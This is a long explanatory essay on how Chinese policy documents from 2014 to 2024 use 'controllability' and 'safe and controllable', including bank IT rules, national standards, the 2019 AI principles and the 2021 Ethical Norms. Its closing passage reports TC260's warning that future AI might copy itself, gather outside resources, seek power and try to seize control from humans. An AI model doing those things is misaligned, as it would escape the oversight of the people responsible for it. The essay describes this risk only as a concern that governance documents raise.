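# Controllability and "safe and controllable" AI in Chinese governance principles

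## What do China's 2019 principles say, and what do the words mean?

Controllability (*kekongxing*, 可控性) is one of the goals that Chinese policy documents set for artificial intelligence (AI) systems. In its technical sense, it means the degree to which a human or other external agent can intervene in how a system works. Chinese officials usually pair it with *anquan* (安全), which covers both "safety" and "security". They had already used the resulting phrase, *anquan kekong* (安全可控), "safe and controllable", in information technology policy before applying it to AI. Western and international lists of AI principles mostly cover human control under other headings, such as oversight or accountability.

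Controllability became part of China's national principles for AI on 17 June 2019, with the publication of the *Governance Principles for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence*. The document uses the word twice, in the preamble and under the fifth of eight principles, but does not define it.

### The committee and the status of its text

The National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Governance Expert Committee wrote the principles. According to New America's *Translation* (2019), a post by a Washington think tank, China's Ministry of Science and Technology established the committee in March 2019 to research policy recommendations and identify areas for international cooperation. The committee's announcement, which accompanies the Chinese text in 国家新一代人工智能治理专业委员会's *新一代人工智能治理原则* (2019), instead gives the parent body as the office that promotes the New Generation Artificial Intelligence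 Development Plan, the AI strategy that the State Council (China's cabinet) released in 2017. The ministry leads that plan, so the two accounts probably describe the same chain of authority.

The committee had seven members. Five came from universities and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, one from the online retailer JD.com and one from Megvii, a computer-vision company. None was a ministry official, but the chairman, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, also advised the government. CSET's *Profiles of Members of China's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Strategic Advisory Committee* lists him as a member of the AI plan's advisory committee, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes him as an important external adviser to the State Council. Before publishing the principles, the committee invited suggestions online, held repeated expert discussions and consulted other parties. Two other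 Chinese bodies, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and an industry alliance, had released their own lists of principles weeks earlier.

The principles have no legal force of their own. The committee presented them as a framework and a guide to action for all parties involved in AI development, and they contain no penalties, deadlines or enforcement body. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists the text as enacted by the central government but summarises its contents as "aspirational" in its entry *Governance Principles for a New Generation of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Committee members seem to have seen the text similarly. *Ethical Principles and Governance Technology Development of AI in China* (Wu, Huang and Gong, 2020), a review co-written by committee member Huang Tiejun, grouped the government's texts with the ethical principles of research institutes and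 companies. Another member, Zeng Yi, told Zhang (2019), in *Principles set to regulate AI research, applications*, that educating developers and the public would be the key to putting the principles into practice.

In brief, the eight principles are these:

1. Harmony and friendliness (和谐友好): AI should serve human well-being and conform to human values, without misuse or abuse.
2. Fairness and justice (公平公正): developers should remove bias and discrimination from data, algorithms and products.
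3. Inclusion and sharing (包容共享): AI should support green and balanced development and narrow the digital divide.
4. Respect for privacy (尊重隐私): individuals should keep their right to know and to choose how others use their personal data.
5. Safe and controllable (安全可控): AI systems should become more transparent, explainable, reliable and controllable.
6. Shared responsibility (共担责任): developers, users and others should answer for their part under an accountability mechanism.
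7. Open collaboration (开放协作): disciplines, sectors and countries should cooperate on governance, with respect for each country's own principles.
8. Agile governance (敏捷治理): those who govern AI should find and resolve risks as the technology develops, and study the risks of more advanced AI ahead of time.

### The fifth principle, phrase by phrase

The fifth principle consists of two Chinese sentences under the heading 安全可控. DigiChina, a project that translates Chinese technology policy, renders the first as saying that AI systems "should continuously improve transparency, explainability, reliability, and controllability" (*Translation*, 2019). Transparency concerns how much outsiders can see of a system, explainability whether people can understand why it produced a given result, and reliability whether it consistently performs as intended. The sentence calls for continuous (不断) improvement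 but sets no level at which a system would count as controllable enough.

The same sentence then lists four qualities that systems should "gradually achieve" (逐步实现): 可审核 (auditable), 可监督 (supervisable), 可追溯 (traceable) and 可信赖 (trustworthy). Each Chinese word combines 可, "can be", with a verb, so that a system *can be* examined, overseen, traced back or trusted. *Kekong* is formed the same way, with 控, "control", as its verb. All five words describe something that a person or an institution does to the system, without specifying who does it.

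The second sentence has no grammatical subject, which is normal in Chinese policy prose, and leaves unstated who is to act. Its first part calls for close attention to the *anquan* of AI systems. The second calls for raising their robustness (鲁棒性), meaning their ability to keep working under unusual conditions, and their resistance to interference (抗干扰性). The third calls for building up a capacity for *anquan* assessment and for *guankong* (管控), a compound of "manage" and "control".

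On the day of release, the website of the state newspaper China Daily published a second English version, the National Governance Committee for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence's *Governance Principles for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The two versions differ on several of the words that matter most here.

| Chinese | Literal sense | DigiChina's translation | English on the state newspaper's site |
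|---|---|---|---|
| 安全可控 | safe or secure, can be controlled | "Secure/safe and controllable" | "Safety and Controllability" |
| 可监督 | can be supervised | "supervisability" | "easier to audit and monitor" |
| 抗干扰性 | resistance to interference | "tamper-resistance" | "anti-interference performance" |
| 安全评估 | *anquan* assessment | "security assessment" | "safety assessment" |
| 管控能力 | capacity to manage and control | "management capabilities" | "control capacities" |

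"Tamper-resistance" suggests an attacker, but interference can equally be noise on a sensor. The last row matters more because the principle combines a capacity of organisations, to *guankong* AI, with a property of systems, controllability. The wording at the end of the principle comes almost word for word from a 2025 goal in the 2017 strategy, which DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) renders as "the formation of AI security assessment and control capabilities". The strategy treats this as a national capacity, on a par with laws and regulations, but the committee left out the reference to China.

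Controllability is both one of the eight principles and an aim of all of them. The committee writes in the preamble that one purpose of the principles is to ensure that AI is *anquan*, reliable and controllable (安全可靠可控).

The committee assigned roles only in the sixth principle, on accountability. It calls for a mechanism that sets out the responsibilities of developers, users and 受用者, the people on the receiving end of a system. The drafters made no such division for controllability. They did not write that the user should be able to stop the system, that the developer should keep the means to correct it, or that a regulator should be able to order changes. The closest a committee member came at the time to saying who should have control was a remark by Li Renhan, whom Zhang quoted as saying that AI was not as "uncontrollable or mystical" as some people thought, and that China's regulatory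 and supervision mechanisms should steer it in the right direction. That gives the controlling role to the regulator, but Li was speaking to a newspaper about AI in general and was not explaining the fifth principle.

### Anquan and kekong

The Chinese word *anquan* covers both "safety" and "security". The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, explained the difference in a translator's note to a draft national standard for generative AI, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2024). In the note, "safety" means preventing accidents and unforeseen problems, and "security" means preventing deliberate abuse or sabotage. CSET used "safety" for most of the draft, although the Chinese drafters' own English title uses "security". In its translation of an earlier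 document, the China Electronics Standardization Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Security Standardization White Paper* (2019), CSET used "security" by default. DigiChina's translation of the 2017 strategy uses both words, with "safe, reliable, and controllable development" in one passage and "secure and controllable" applications in another.

The choice between "safe" and "secure" changes what an English reader takes the subject to be. "Safe and controllable AI" sounds like research on systems that malfunction or slip out of human direction, while "secure and controllable AI" sounds like cyber defence and government procurement. Translators who write "safe/secure" leave the choice to the reader, and the 2024 draft standard shows why that is prudent. Its drafters used the single word *anquan* to cover erroneous output, injection attacks on models, the continuity of chip supply, and content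 that incites people to overthrow the socialist system. CSET summarizes the draft as mainly about keeping AI from generating content that the Communist Party finds objectionable, which a reader would not guess from the word "Safety" in the English title.

*Kekong* is the simpler word, but it too has more than one use, and Xi Jinping used it in two ways in an April 2025 speech on AI to a study session of the Politburo, the party's top leadership body. According to the Chinese readout from the state news agency Xinhua (2025), he called for a system of basic AI software and hardware that is *zizhu kekong* (自主可控), and later for AI that is *anquan*, reliable and *kekong*. *Zizhu kekong* describes technology that China can make and maintain without depending on foreign suppliers, and Xi used it directly after a call to master high-end chips. *Zizhu* on its own is usually translated as "indigenous"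 or "independent", and DigiChina's *Lexicon* (2022) connects it with a long tradition of industrial self-reliance. CSET's English version of the readout, Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), translates the phrase as "autonomously controllable". This is literal but easy to misread, because "autonomous" in writing about AI normally describes a machine that acts without people.

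Translators also turn "controllable" into "control". In 2018 Xi called for AI to be *anquan*, reliable and *kekong*, which CSET's version of the white paper renders as "the security, reliability, and control of artificial intelligence". In *New principles in place for future AI growth*, a China Daily report from the day the principles were released, Zhang (2019) gave their aim as "the safety and control of AI technologies". A machine may be controllable even if nobody ever intervenes, but "control" implies that somebody exercises it, and an English reader will naturally ask who.

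By 2019 the three-part formula was standard official language. The 2017 strategy contains it, and Xi used it at the Politburo's first study session on AI in October 2018, according to dbw.cn (2018), a Chinese news site. Officials still use it. The vice-minister of justice, Li Mingzheng, did so at an internet conference in Wuzhen in November 2025, according to China Daily (2025). AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the organisation Concordia AI, calls it a well-known slogan and reports that an April 2025 essay by the Minister of State Security applied it to new technologies in general. So the appearance of "controllable" in a Chinese document is weak evidence that its drafters had thought about controlling AI systems. The fifth principle is better evidence, because the committee applied the word to AI *systems*, whereas the 2017 strategy had applied it to AI's "development" and "applications".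 The committee also listed it with explainability and reliability, which engineers try to measure.

### From principles to binding rules

Chinese AI governance documents differ in force, and the same phrase can mean more or less depending on where it appears. Principles such as those of 2019, and the ethical norms that followed in 2021, have the least force. Frameworks rank above them. The main one is the non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, published in 2024 and revised in 2025. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the revision as a technical document of the committee. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) explains that the document centers on pairing specific risks with technical countermeasures, and expects it to serve as a technical reference and perhaps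 as a foundation for later policy.

National standards come next. Those labelled GB/T are recommended and not in themselves mandatory. Binding rules, from government departments or the legislature, are at the top. China has no general AI statute so far. The best-known text for one is a model law by scholars around Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, which reached its third version in March 2025. AI Safety in China stresses that it is an expert proposal, not an official draft.

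The rules for generative AI show how a technical document can become a national standard. TC260 published the document in February 2024, and by May it had become the draft national standard. The draft gave numbers where the 2019 committee had written "gradually". For example, a provider may not collect data from a source if more than 5 per cent of that source's data is illegal or "unhealthy". The final standard took effect on 1 November 2025. It is only recommended, but according to China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), developers must file any model with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before they can legally launch it, and the model must pass the administration's standards. If so, the recommended standard is close to compulsory for anyone who wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public.

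Translations of the character 应 illustrate the difference in force between the 2019 principles and the generative AI standard. The committee wrote in 2019 that all parties 应 follow its principles, and translators used "should". CSET translates the same character in the standard as "shall", because Chinese standards use 应 for requirements and 宜 for recommendations.

The Politburo's study sessions fall outside this ladder. They create no legal duties, but they are used partly to send signals to lower officials, as DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) notes, and a phrase from Xi's readout can later appear at every level.

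### Three readings of "controllable"

Since the committee named no controller, readers have had to supply one, and they have done so in three ways.

On the technical reading, controllability is a property of the system, meaning that people can direct, interrupt and correct it. This reading fits the wording of the fifth principle most closely, because the word appears there alongside other engineering properties. Some later Chinese commentary also supports it. China Daily reported that Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, explained a principle that TC260 added to its framework in 2025 as a guard against runaway risks and a way to keep AI "firmly under human control". However, the 2019 text neither defines controllability nor gives a test for it, so the fit depends on the words listed alongside it.

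Little in the 2019 principles suggests that "controllable" refers to China's control of its own technology. The committee did not use *zizhu* or mention foreign suppliers, and its seventh principle encourages cooperation across borders. Xi's phrase *zizhu kekong* does refer to national control, as does the 2024 draft standard's requirement that providers assess the continuity of their chip supply.

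On the state-control reading, AI is controllable when the party-state can determine what it does and, above all, what it says. Writers in The Strategist, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's commentary site, argue that the Chinese government has adopted a definition of AI safety that puts regime security above human wellbeing. China Media Project draws a similar conclusion from the generative AI standard, which lists violations of "core socialist values" first among 31 risks. Its researcher also asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend exchange programmes for Uyghur cultural preservation; two replied with template statements about the government's work and named no programme. This is good evidence of what the authorities mean by *anquan*. It is relevant to *kekong* only indirectly, because the two words are paired, though the use of *guankong* in the fifth principle gives the argument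 some support in the 2019 text.

Each of the three readings implies different content in later documents. If the technical sense applies, standards writers should have defined controllability and ways to test it, including whether an operator's stop command works. If the term means national control, there should be rules about where chips and software come from. If it means state control, there should be rules about content and powers for the regulator to approve or withdraw a system. A single document may well fit more than one reading, as the 2024 draft does by putting both chip supply and political content under *anquan*.

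## Where did "secure and controllable" come from before it was applied to AI?

Chinese regulators applied *anquan kekong* to bank computers almost five years before the expert committee applied it to AI. In banking, translators nearly always wrote "secure and controllable", and the main dispute over the phrase was about trade, because foreign companies doubted their products could ever qualify.

### The banking rules of 2014

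The China Banking Regulatory Commission (CBRC), then the banking supervisor, issued Circular 39 on 3 September 2014 with three other government bodies, including the Ministry of Science and Technology, which later set up the AI committee. The circular told banks to use more "secure and controllable" information technology and, unlike the AI principles, defined the term.

*Cyber Security and the Impact on Banks in China* (2015), a guide by the accounting firm KPMG, explains the circular to banks, and its Chinese edition gives the definition in the original. Under this definition, secure and controllable technology meets the information security needs of banking, and its technology, outsourcing and supply chain risks are controllable (风险可控). Here *kekong* ("controllable") describes the risks rather than the machines, and the bank has to control them.

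Chen, Han and Zhang, lawyers at the Chinese firm King & Wood Mallesons, describe the three risks in more detail:

- Technology risk is the ordinary risk of faults and misuse in a bank's equipment. A bank must not lose its ability to identify, monitor and control this risk because it has adopted some product, and the supplier owes it the knowledge and tools to do so.
- Outsourcing risk is the danger that a bank which hands work to a contractor loses its own technical ability, suffers an interruption or leaks information.
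- Supply chain risk is the danger that a bank cannot get repairs, support or upgrades, either because the supply has stopped or because of intellectual property restrictions, and that its systems then fail.

The circular also required each bank to raise its use of secure and controllable technology by at least 15 per cent a year from 2015, until it reached 75 per cent in 2019. Even a bank that started from zero could meet this target by adding 15 percentage points a year. Banks also had to spend at least 5 per cent of their annual IT budget on research into such systems.

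Circular 317, which the CBRC and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology issued on 26 December 2014, turned the definition into specific requirements for each of 10 categories and 68 subcategories of bank technology. According to the banking team at King & Wood Mallesons, vendors generally had to set up research and service centres in China. For certain products, they also had to file the source code with the CBRC, and Chinese citizens or institutions had to own or control the intellectual property. Out-Law, a legal news service, cited press reports of the quotas: at least 10 per cent of new software, at least 50 per cent of new anti-virus software, every new desktop computer, and 80 per cent of new air conditioning for machine rooms.

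The regulators had a technical argument for some of this. Chinese banks ran their core business on large mainframe computers, and the vendors did not share the source code of the operating systems and databases. As KPMG's Chinese edition explains, a bank could not quickly fix a fault in software it could not read. The regulators therefore wanted banks to move gradually to clusters of ordinary servers running open-source software.

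Still, the checklist went well beyond the definition. Circular 39 concerned what a bank could do with its technology, while much of Circular 317 concerned who made the technology, who owned it and where the vendor did its research. The filing rule also gave the regulator source code, which does not by itself help a bank repair anything.

### Was it disguised protection?

Foreign companies objected at once. Schaub, in *Securing China's Banking IT*, described a panic among financial institutions and vendors, many of whom saw the rules as another step towards shutting foreigners out of the market. Akin Gump's *USTR Report Highlights Trade Concerns with China's Banking Opinions* (2015) reports that the Office of the United States Trade Representative took up the rules in its annual review of telecommunications trade, and lists the requirements on source code, "indigenous" intellectual property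 and "controllable" supply chains. According to Chen and colleagues, Barack Obama raised the matter with Xi Jinping, and some critics thought the rules broke China's commitments to the World Trade Organization.

The critics could cite KPMG, which described the overall objective of Circular 39 as a policy "to accelerate the localisation of domestic IT in the banking industry". They could also cite the lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons, who found a preference for domestic vendors, "though not in an express manner", and suggested that banks turn to such vendors more often. Both are advisers' readings of the rules, not official statements of purpose. The reporting form is stronger evidence because it came from the regulator. According to KPMG's Chinese edition, banks had to state the type and nationality of their vendors when they assessed themselves for the CBRC. A regulator interested only in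 the three risks would have less use for vendors' nationality, though it does bear on whether a foreign government could cut off supply.

The CBRC responded in early 2015 with an explanatory note saying that a product's nationality was not a necessary consideration. It relaxed the intellectual property rule for software bundled with a machine, so that vendors needed only to prove a lawful source or lawful rights, and foreign products could qualify. KPMG read the note as leaving considerable room to negotiate over source code. Later, after foreign trade groups had urged China to suspend the rules, foreign ministry spokesman Hong Lei told reporters that the authorities were amending them after taking advice from various parties. He defended the aim, saying banking needed better information security and many countries had laws for the purpose.

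Reuters (2015) found in a translation of the draft that the rules would first cover products in which domestic suppliers were already strong, so foreign firms stood to lose less than they had feared. The banks depended most on foreign vendors for mainframes and databases, but the regulators asked only for research in those areas. Starting with what Chinese firms could already supply is consistent with both industrial planning and careful supervision, since a careful supervisor would not want banks to replace their core systems with untried ones.

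The definition makes the two motives hard to separate. Supply chain risk includes intellectual property restrictions, so requiring Chinese ownership does lower that risk, but it also brings business to Chinese firms. Mondaq's *International IT Companies Face Continuing Headwinds in China* attributes the rules to both distrust of foreign technology and an effort to help local products move up the value chain. That seems right for most of the checklist, though the quota for air conditioners is harder to explain by information security.

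Later in 2015, after the amendments, CBRC officials called in Cisco, IBM, Microsoft and other Western companies to tell them that the bank procurement rules were coming back and to ask for comments, according to Finextra's *China revives controversial bank procurement rules*.

### From bank rules to national law

China's legislature included the phrase in the National Security Law of July 2015. Article 24 calls for faster development of strategic technologies that are *zizhu kekong*, "indigenous and controllable". Article 25 calls for core network technology, critical infrastructure, and the information systems and data of important fields to be *anquan kekong*, "secure and controllable". The law defines neither phrase. "The state" (国家) is the grammatical subject of both articles, whereas in the banking definition the bank was to control the risks.

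The Cybersecurity Law, which the legislature adopted in November 2016, uses different wording in the comparable provision. Article 16 directs governments to promote network products and services that are *anquan kexin* (安全可信), "secure and trustworthy". But the law also requires operators of critical information infrastructure, such as power grids, to go through a security review before buying products that may affect national security, and the rules for that review use "controllable" again.

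The Cyberspace Administration of China published a draft of those rules on 4 February 2017. Hunton (2017), an American law firm, explained that the reviewers would verify whether a product was "secure and controllable" and noted that the draft gave no exact requirements for this. Instead the reviewers would weigh five risks:

1. that someone illegally controls, interferes with or suspends the product or service;
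2. risks that arise in its development, delivery and technical support;
3. that the provider uses it to collect, store, process or use personal information illegally;
4. that the provider exploits its users' dependence to compete unfairly or harm their interests;
5. any other risk to national security or the public interest.

This list is closer to the banking definition than to the banking checklist. It has no quotas and no test of who owns the intellectual property. Its first item lists outside control of a product as a danger, so calling a product controllable partly means that the wrong people cannot control it. The fifth item gives reviewers wide discretion, and a foreign vendor could reasonably worry about how they would use it.

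### GB/T 36630: three rights of the user

The fullest definition of the phrase is in a national standard titled 信息安全技术 信息技术产品安全可控评价指标, roughly "evaluation indicators for the *anquan kekong* of information technology products". Its official English title awkwardly uses "controllability evaluation index for security". TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, managed the drafting. The standard's five parts cover general principles, central processors, operating systems, office software and general-purpose computers. All five were published on 17 September 2018 and took effect on 1 April 2019, eleven weeks before the AI principles came out.

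In its general principles, the Standardization Administration of China's *GB/T 36630.1-2018* (2018) sets out three rights that a user needs to hold against the supplier in order to trust a product.

| Right of the user | What it means | What the supplier may not do |
|---|---|---|
| Data control | The user controls its own data | Obtain the user's data in any form without authorization |
| Product control | The user controls the products it owns and uses | Control or manipulate the product over the network without authorization |
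| Product selection | The user chooses freely which products to use | Exploit the user's dependence, for example by forcing updates, withholding reasonable support or maliciously cutting off supply |

Here the drafters identify the user as the controller and the supplier as the party whose power they want to limit. The AI committee left that question open a few months later. The third right also explains why "controllability" came to include the choice of products. A customer who cannot leave a supplier has in practice lost control, even if the product works perfectly.

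Evaluators first check a product against any priority items. A product that fails one gets zero points, and the evaluation stops. If the product passes, or if its part of the standard has no priority items, they go on to the general items on research and production, supply chain, and operation and maintenance. The supply chain items cover whether the supplier can keep delivering and whether its core components are controllable and traceable. The operation and maintenance items cover the speed and continuity of service and the supplier's handling of data.

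When an agency applies for an evaluation of a processor for its servers, the evaluator collects samples, documents and evidence from the supplier. The processor part of the Standardization Administration of China's standard, *GB/T 36630.2-2018* (2018), makes intellectual property a priority item, so the supplier must lawfully own or use the rights in its product. If a court has ruled that the processor's design infringes another firm's patent and the supplier has done nothing about it, the processor scores zero, however reliable its supply and however good its service. If the supplier has properly resolved the infringement, for example by buying a licence, the ruling no longer forces a zero. The evaluator then examines how the supplier designs, manufactures, packages and tests the chip, followed by its supply chain and service.

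An operating system's score would not drop to zero if its supplier lost the same kind of lawsuit, because the Standardization Administration of China's *GB/T 36630.3-2018* (2018) has no priority item. It uses eight general indicators, including design transparency, product reproducibility and the supplier's ability to develop the key technology itself.

As written, these rules are less restrictive for foreign firms than Circular 317 was. A supplier may "own or use" intellectual property, so a licence is enough, and the rules do not list Chinese ownership as a condition. They also call for non-discriminatory indicators and uniform scoring of similar products. The critics would answer that the lawful use of intellectual property must also meet "policy requirements", and that the named drafters of the processor part include the Chinese processor makers Loongson, Zhaoxin, Phytium and Hygon. The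 introduction to that part also lists the healthy and rapid development of the processor industry as an aim. A standard can both protect users and promote an industry, but the companies that helped write this one had an interest in how it scored their rivals.

The drafters state that they evaluate controllability separately from a product's security functions and security performance, which is the most important limit for the phrase's later use in AI. An evaluator therefore does not ask whether the processor resists attack. The three rights also don't cover whether a system obeys its operator, because the drafters were worried about suppliers, not about machines that behave unexpectedly. The rights also fit many AI services badly. When a chatbot runs on the provider's computers, the user has data to protect and can choose another provider, but owns no product that the provider could take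 over.

### How "indigenous and controllable" differs

*Zizhu kekong* also concerns who holds the technology. A foreign database could in principle be *anquan kekong* for a bank that can inspect it, maintain it and count on its supply. It would not be *zizhu kekong* in the usual sense, because China could not make or maintain it alone. A Chinese-made chip with a backdoor for its manufacturer would be indigenous but would violate the user's right to control the product.

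Officials and companies did not always distinguish *anquan kekong* (secure and controllable) from *zizhu kekong* (independently controllable). According to KPMG's Chinese edition, the banking rules aim to make information technology *anquan kekong* and important information systems *zizhu kekong*, which suggests a higher bar for the systems that matter most. KPMG's English version translates the second goal as the ability of critical systems "to be independently controlled by the organisation", which makes the bank, not the country, the independent party. Chen and colleagues found the public divided on whether independent control meant localisation. Some in the industry thought it did not, as long as a foreign manufacturer shared its intellectual property or set up a joint venture or technical centre in China.

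The difficulty lies in the word *zizhu*. *Measuring China's Technological Self-Reliance Drive* (Ding 2023) traces the argument over the same word in *zizhu chuangxin*, "indigenous innovation". Narrowly, it means reducing dependence on foreign suppliers of critical technology. More broadly, it includes adapting technology from abroad. Liu Xielin, a Chinese scholar of technology policy, told *Science*: "We don't say that 'indigenous' means developed by China alone." Official measures have the same problem. Ding points out that China's target of making 70 per cent of its own chips by 2025 counted the output of factories in China owned by Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC, companies that a foreign government can restrain.

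China also depended heavily on foreign AI software when Ding wrote. He cites a survey of 1,578 computer vision students and researchers, published in February 2021, in which over 70 per cent of those employed in the field used PyTorch, a programming framework from Facebook, and only 6.5 per cent had used a Chinese one. This dependence is the background to Xi's call in April 2025 for *zizhu kekong* AI software and hardware. That call concerns suppliers, whereas his call at the same Politburo session for safe, reliable and controllable AI does not.

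Self-reliance has also become a more explicit policy since the banking dispute. *A Policymaker's Guide to China's Technology Security Strategy* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, reports that Document 79 of 2022 set a 2027 deadline for ending dependence on Western information and communications technology. This is good evidence for what the foreign vendors feared in 2015, but weaker evidence about the regulators' motives at that time, because American policy had changed in between. Export controls on the Chinese telecommunications company ZTE in 2018 alarmed policymakers in Beijing, and Washington restricted chip sales to China in October 2022. By then, Chinese firms had experienced a supplier's sudden withdrawal, which the CBRC had listed as a risk in 2014.

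### Controllability of information

Chinese writers on information security also use *kekongxing* to describe a property of information itself. Specialists generally define secure information by three attributes: confidentiality (only authorized people can read it), integrity (nobody has improperly changed it) and availability (those who need it can get it). Liu Jinrui (2021), a legal scholar at the China Law Society, argued in the journal *Global Law Review* that these three no longer suffice once organisations move, combine and analyse data on a large scale. He proposed adding two attributes for the *use* of data, controllability and legitimacy (正当性).

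In Liu's proposals, the controller is the state. He wanted it to have a system for identifying "important data", impose security duties on those who process it, bring it into the cybersecurity review and regulate its export. The bank or agency that buys a product, which is the main focus of GB/T 36630, would be one of the parties under the state's control.

This usage matters for AI because language models produce information. Liu's sense of "controllable" raises questions about where a model's data came from, what others may do with that data and who may decide, whereas the engineering sense raises the question of whether an operator can stop the model. Liu was writing about data legislation two years after the AI principles, so we can't infer from his article what the 2019 committee meant. But he is a Chinese legal scholar who used the same word, in the name of national security, to mean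 state control over how others use information.

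## How have Chinese documents since 2019 defined controllability for AI?

Chinese drafters have given controllability several meanings since 2019, and none has become standard. An industry alliance described it as people taking over a system, while security specialists described it as preventing a system's abuse. In 2021 the government's expert committee defined it as a set of rights, including the right to suspend an AI system at any time. The AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260 revised in September 2025, focuses on humans keeping the final decision. Most of these drafters named "humans" as the controller without saying which humans, and none of their documents is legally binding.

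### Takeover and abuse: two meanings from 2019

China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance circulated a draft "joint pledge" for comment a few weeks before the expert committee published its principles. Article 5 is headed "Secure/safe and controllable" in DigiChina's *Chinese AI Alliance Drafts Self-Discipline 'Joint Pledge'* (2019). Companies, universities and research institutes that sign would commit to keeping their AI systems safe, reliable and controllable throughout the life cycle. They would also ensure that humans can supervise a system and promptly take it over, to avoid harm from a loss of control.

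This is more specific than the committee's fifth principle, which calls for continuous improvement, because the alliance described something a person must be able to do quickly. Taking over is also more demanding than switching off. A driver who takes over a self-driving car has to steer it, so the car must hand over control early enough for the driver to cope. The alliance did not say which humans it meant. For a self-driving car it would be the driver, but for a system that recommends videos it would more plausibly be an engineer at the company.

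Signatories are responsible for making takeover possible. Under Article 11, they should also make controllability and the other principles more measurable and develop ways to assess them, which suggests the alliance knew it had no measure yet. The pledge is voluntary. Signatories would accept "society's supervision", but the draft contains no penalties, and the alliance itself interprets the text.

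An explicit definition followed in October 2019, in a white paper on AI security standards published by the China Electronics Standardization Institute. A TC260 working group on big data security wrote the paper with companies including Baidu, Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent and IBM's Chinese subsidiary. It defined controllability as the ability to control AI assets to prevent people from abusing AI, "intentionally or unintentionally". The term also included predictability and verifiability, meaning that a system keeps records and that people can test whether it works.

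The danger in this definition comes mostly from people. The group's examples of abuse include criminals who used synthetic speech to pose as their victims' relatives, and a university team's program that solved website verification codes within 0.05 seconds. The group also cited a draft international report that counts excessive reliance on AI as misuse. Someone who controls the "assets" (the models, data, infrastructure and applications) can keep them away from a fraudster without being able to interrupt the system while it runs, which is the ability the industry alliance wanted.

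The white paper shows that this meaning came from cybersecurity. The working group listed controllability among the traditional attributes of cybersecurity, alongside confidentiality, integrity and availability, two years before Liu Jinrui proposed adding it to those three. It then extended the list for AI with attributes such as robustness, transparency and fairness. But when the group defined AI security at the end of the chapter, it named seven of its eight attributes and left out controllability. This may be an oversight, since the group was adapting the Cybersecurity Law's definition of cybersecurity. Still, its plan for future standards has entries for privacy, supply chains and smart door locks, but none for controllability.

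### Rights to decline, leave and suspend

On 5 January 2021, TC260 issued a practice guide on preventing the ethical risks of AI, which include a "loss-of-control risk". According to SESEC, an office that follows Chinese standards on behalf of European standards bodies, the guide is addressed to organisations and individuals who research, design, manufacture and deploy AI, and its preventive measures are arranged by activity, ending with use by customers. SESEC's summary mentions risks to social values, individual rights, fairness and clear responsibility, but not loss of control. SESEC concludes that the guide will ensure that AI is safe and controllable, although compliance is voluntary. The guide classed loss of control as an ethical risk, and TC260 kept that classification in 2024.

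The expert committee that had written the 2019 principles published its *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence* on 25 September 2021, to work out those principles in more detail. The fourth of six basic norms has the heading 确保可控可信, "ensuring controllability and trustworthiness". Under the Chinese text, humans (人类) should have:

- full power to make their own decisions;
- the right to choose whether to accept a service that AI provides;
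- the right to leave an interaction with AI at any time;
- the right to suspend the operation of an AI system at any time.

The norm ends by calling for AI to remain under human control at all times.

Two English translations differ on how far these powers go. CSET's version, the National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Governance Specialist Committee's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021), gives humans the right to "terminate" a system. The version in the AGORA database, the Chinese central government's *Ethical Norms for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2021), uses "suspend". The Chinese verb is 中止, to break off something that may resume, so "suspend" is closer. Suspending a system is a smaller power than shutting it down for good. The AGORA version also uses the phrase "meaningful human control", which is familiar from the debate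 over autonomous weapons. The Chinese has only "human control", so English readers could wrongly think the committee set a standard for the quality of that control.

Nobody can hold all four powers over every system. A chatbot user can close the window but cannot suspend the chatbot for everyone else, and the committee almost certainly did not intend to allow that. The power to suspend makes sense only for whoever runs the system, or for an authority above them. The word 人类 can mean both "people" and "humankind", so it leaves unclear who holds which power. The rights to decline and to leave do belong to ordinary users. They resemble the right to choose products in GB/T 36630, although the aim there was to let customers leave a supplier.

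The committee assigned practical duties in the later articles. Developers should improve controllability. The passage on this repeats the fifth principle of 2019, including the word "gradually", and adds terms such as "understandable", "verifiable" and "predictable". Suppliers should give users (用户) a simple way to choose or leave a product's "AI mode". They should also monitor their systems and be ready to help "relevant entities" (相关主体) intervene in them "in accordance with laws and regulations". "Relevant entities" would cover business customers and, on the most natural reading, regulators too. Those who use AI should learn to operate and maintain it and to respond to emergencies.

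The Norms have little force because, as CSET noted, the committee did not specify any means of enforcement or punishment. But Article 25 put them into effect on the day of publication, so AGORA's entry understates their status by labeling them a proposal that the government has not yet enacted. Article 24 lets government departments, companies, universities and associations write more detailed norms of their own. Developers could therefore treat the right to suspend as official policy, but users could not sue over it on the basis of the Norms alone.

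### Framework 1.0 and the key-sector user

Xi Jinping proposed the Global AI Governance Initiative, a mainly diplomatic document, in October 2023. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry, opened its 2024 report on AI risk governance (人工智能风险治理报告) with the Initiative's call to keep improving the safety, reliability, controllability and fairness of AI technology. As in the fifth principle, controllability here is a quality that technology can have more of, and the Initiative's call does not specify who should have control. The Initiative mattered for later documents mainly because TC260 wrote its own framework to implement it.

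TC260 released the first version of its *AI Safety Governance Framework* on 9 September 2024. In the official English text, none of the four governance principles is about human control, and the stated aim is AI that is "safe, reliable, equitable, and transparent". That list omits "controllable", which officials had used alongside "safe" and "reliable" for years. TC260 addressed controllability mainly by warning that AI may become uncontrollable in the future, which it listed as the last of the ethical risks, after discrimination and the disruption of the social order. It wrote that such an AI might acquire outside resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware, seek external power and try to seize control from humans.

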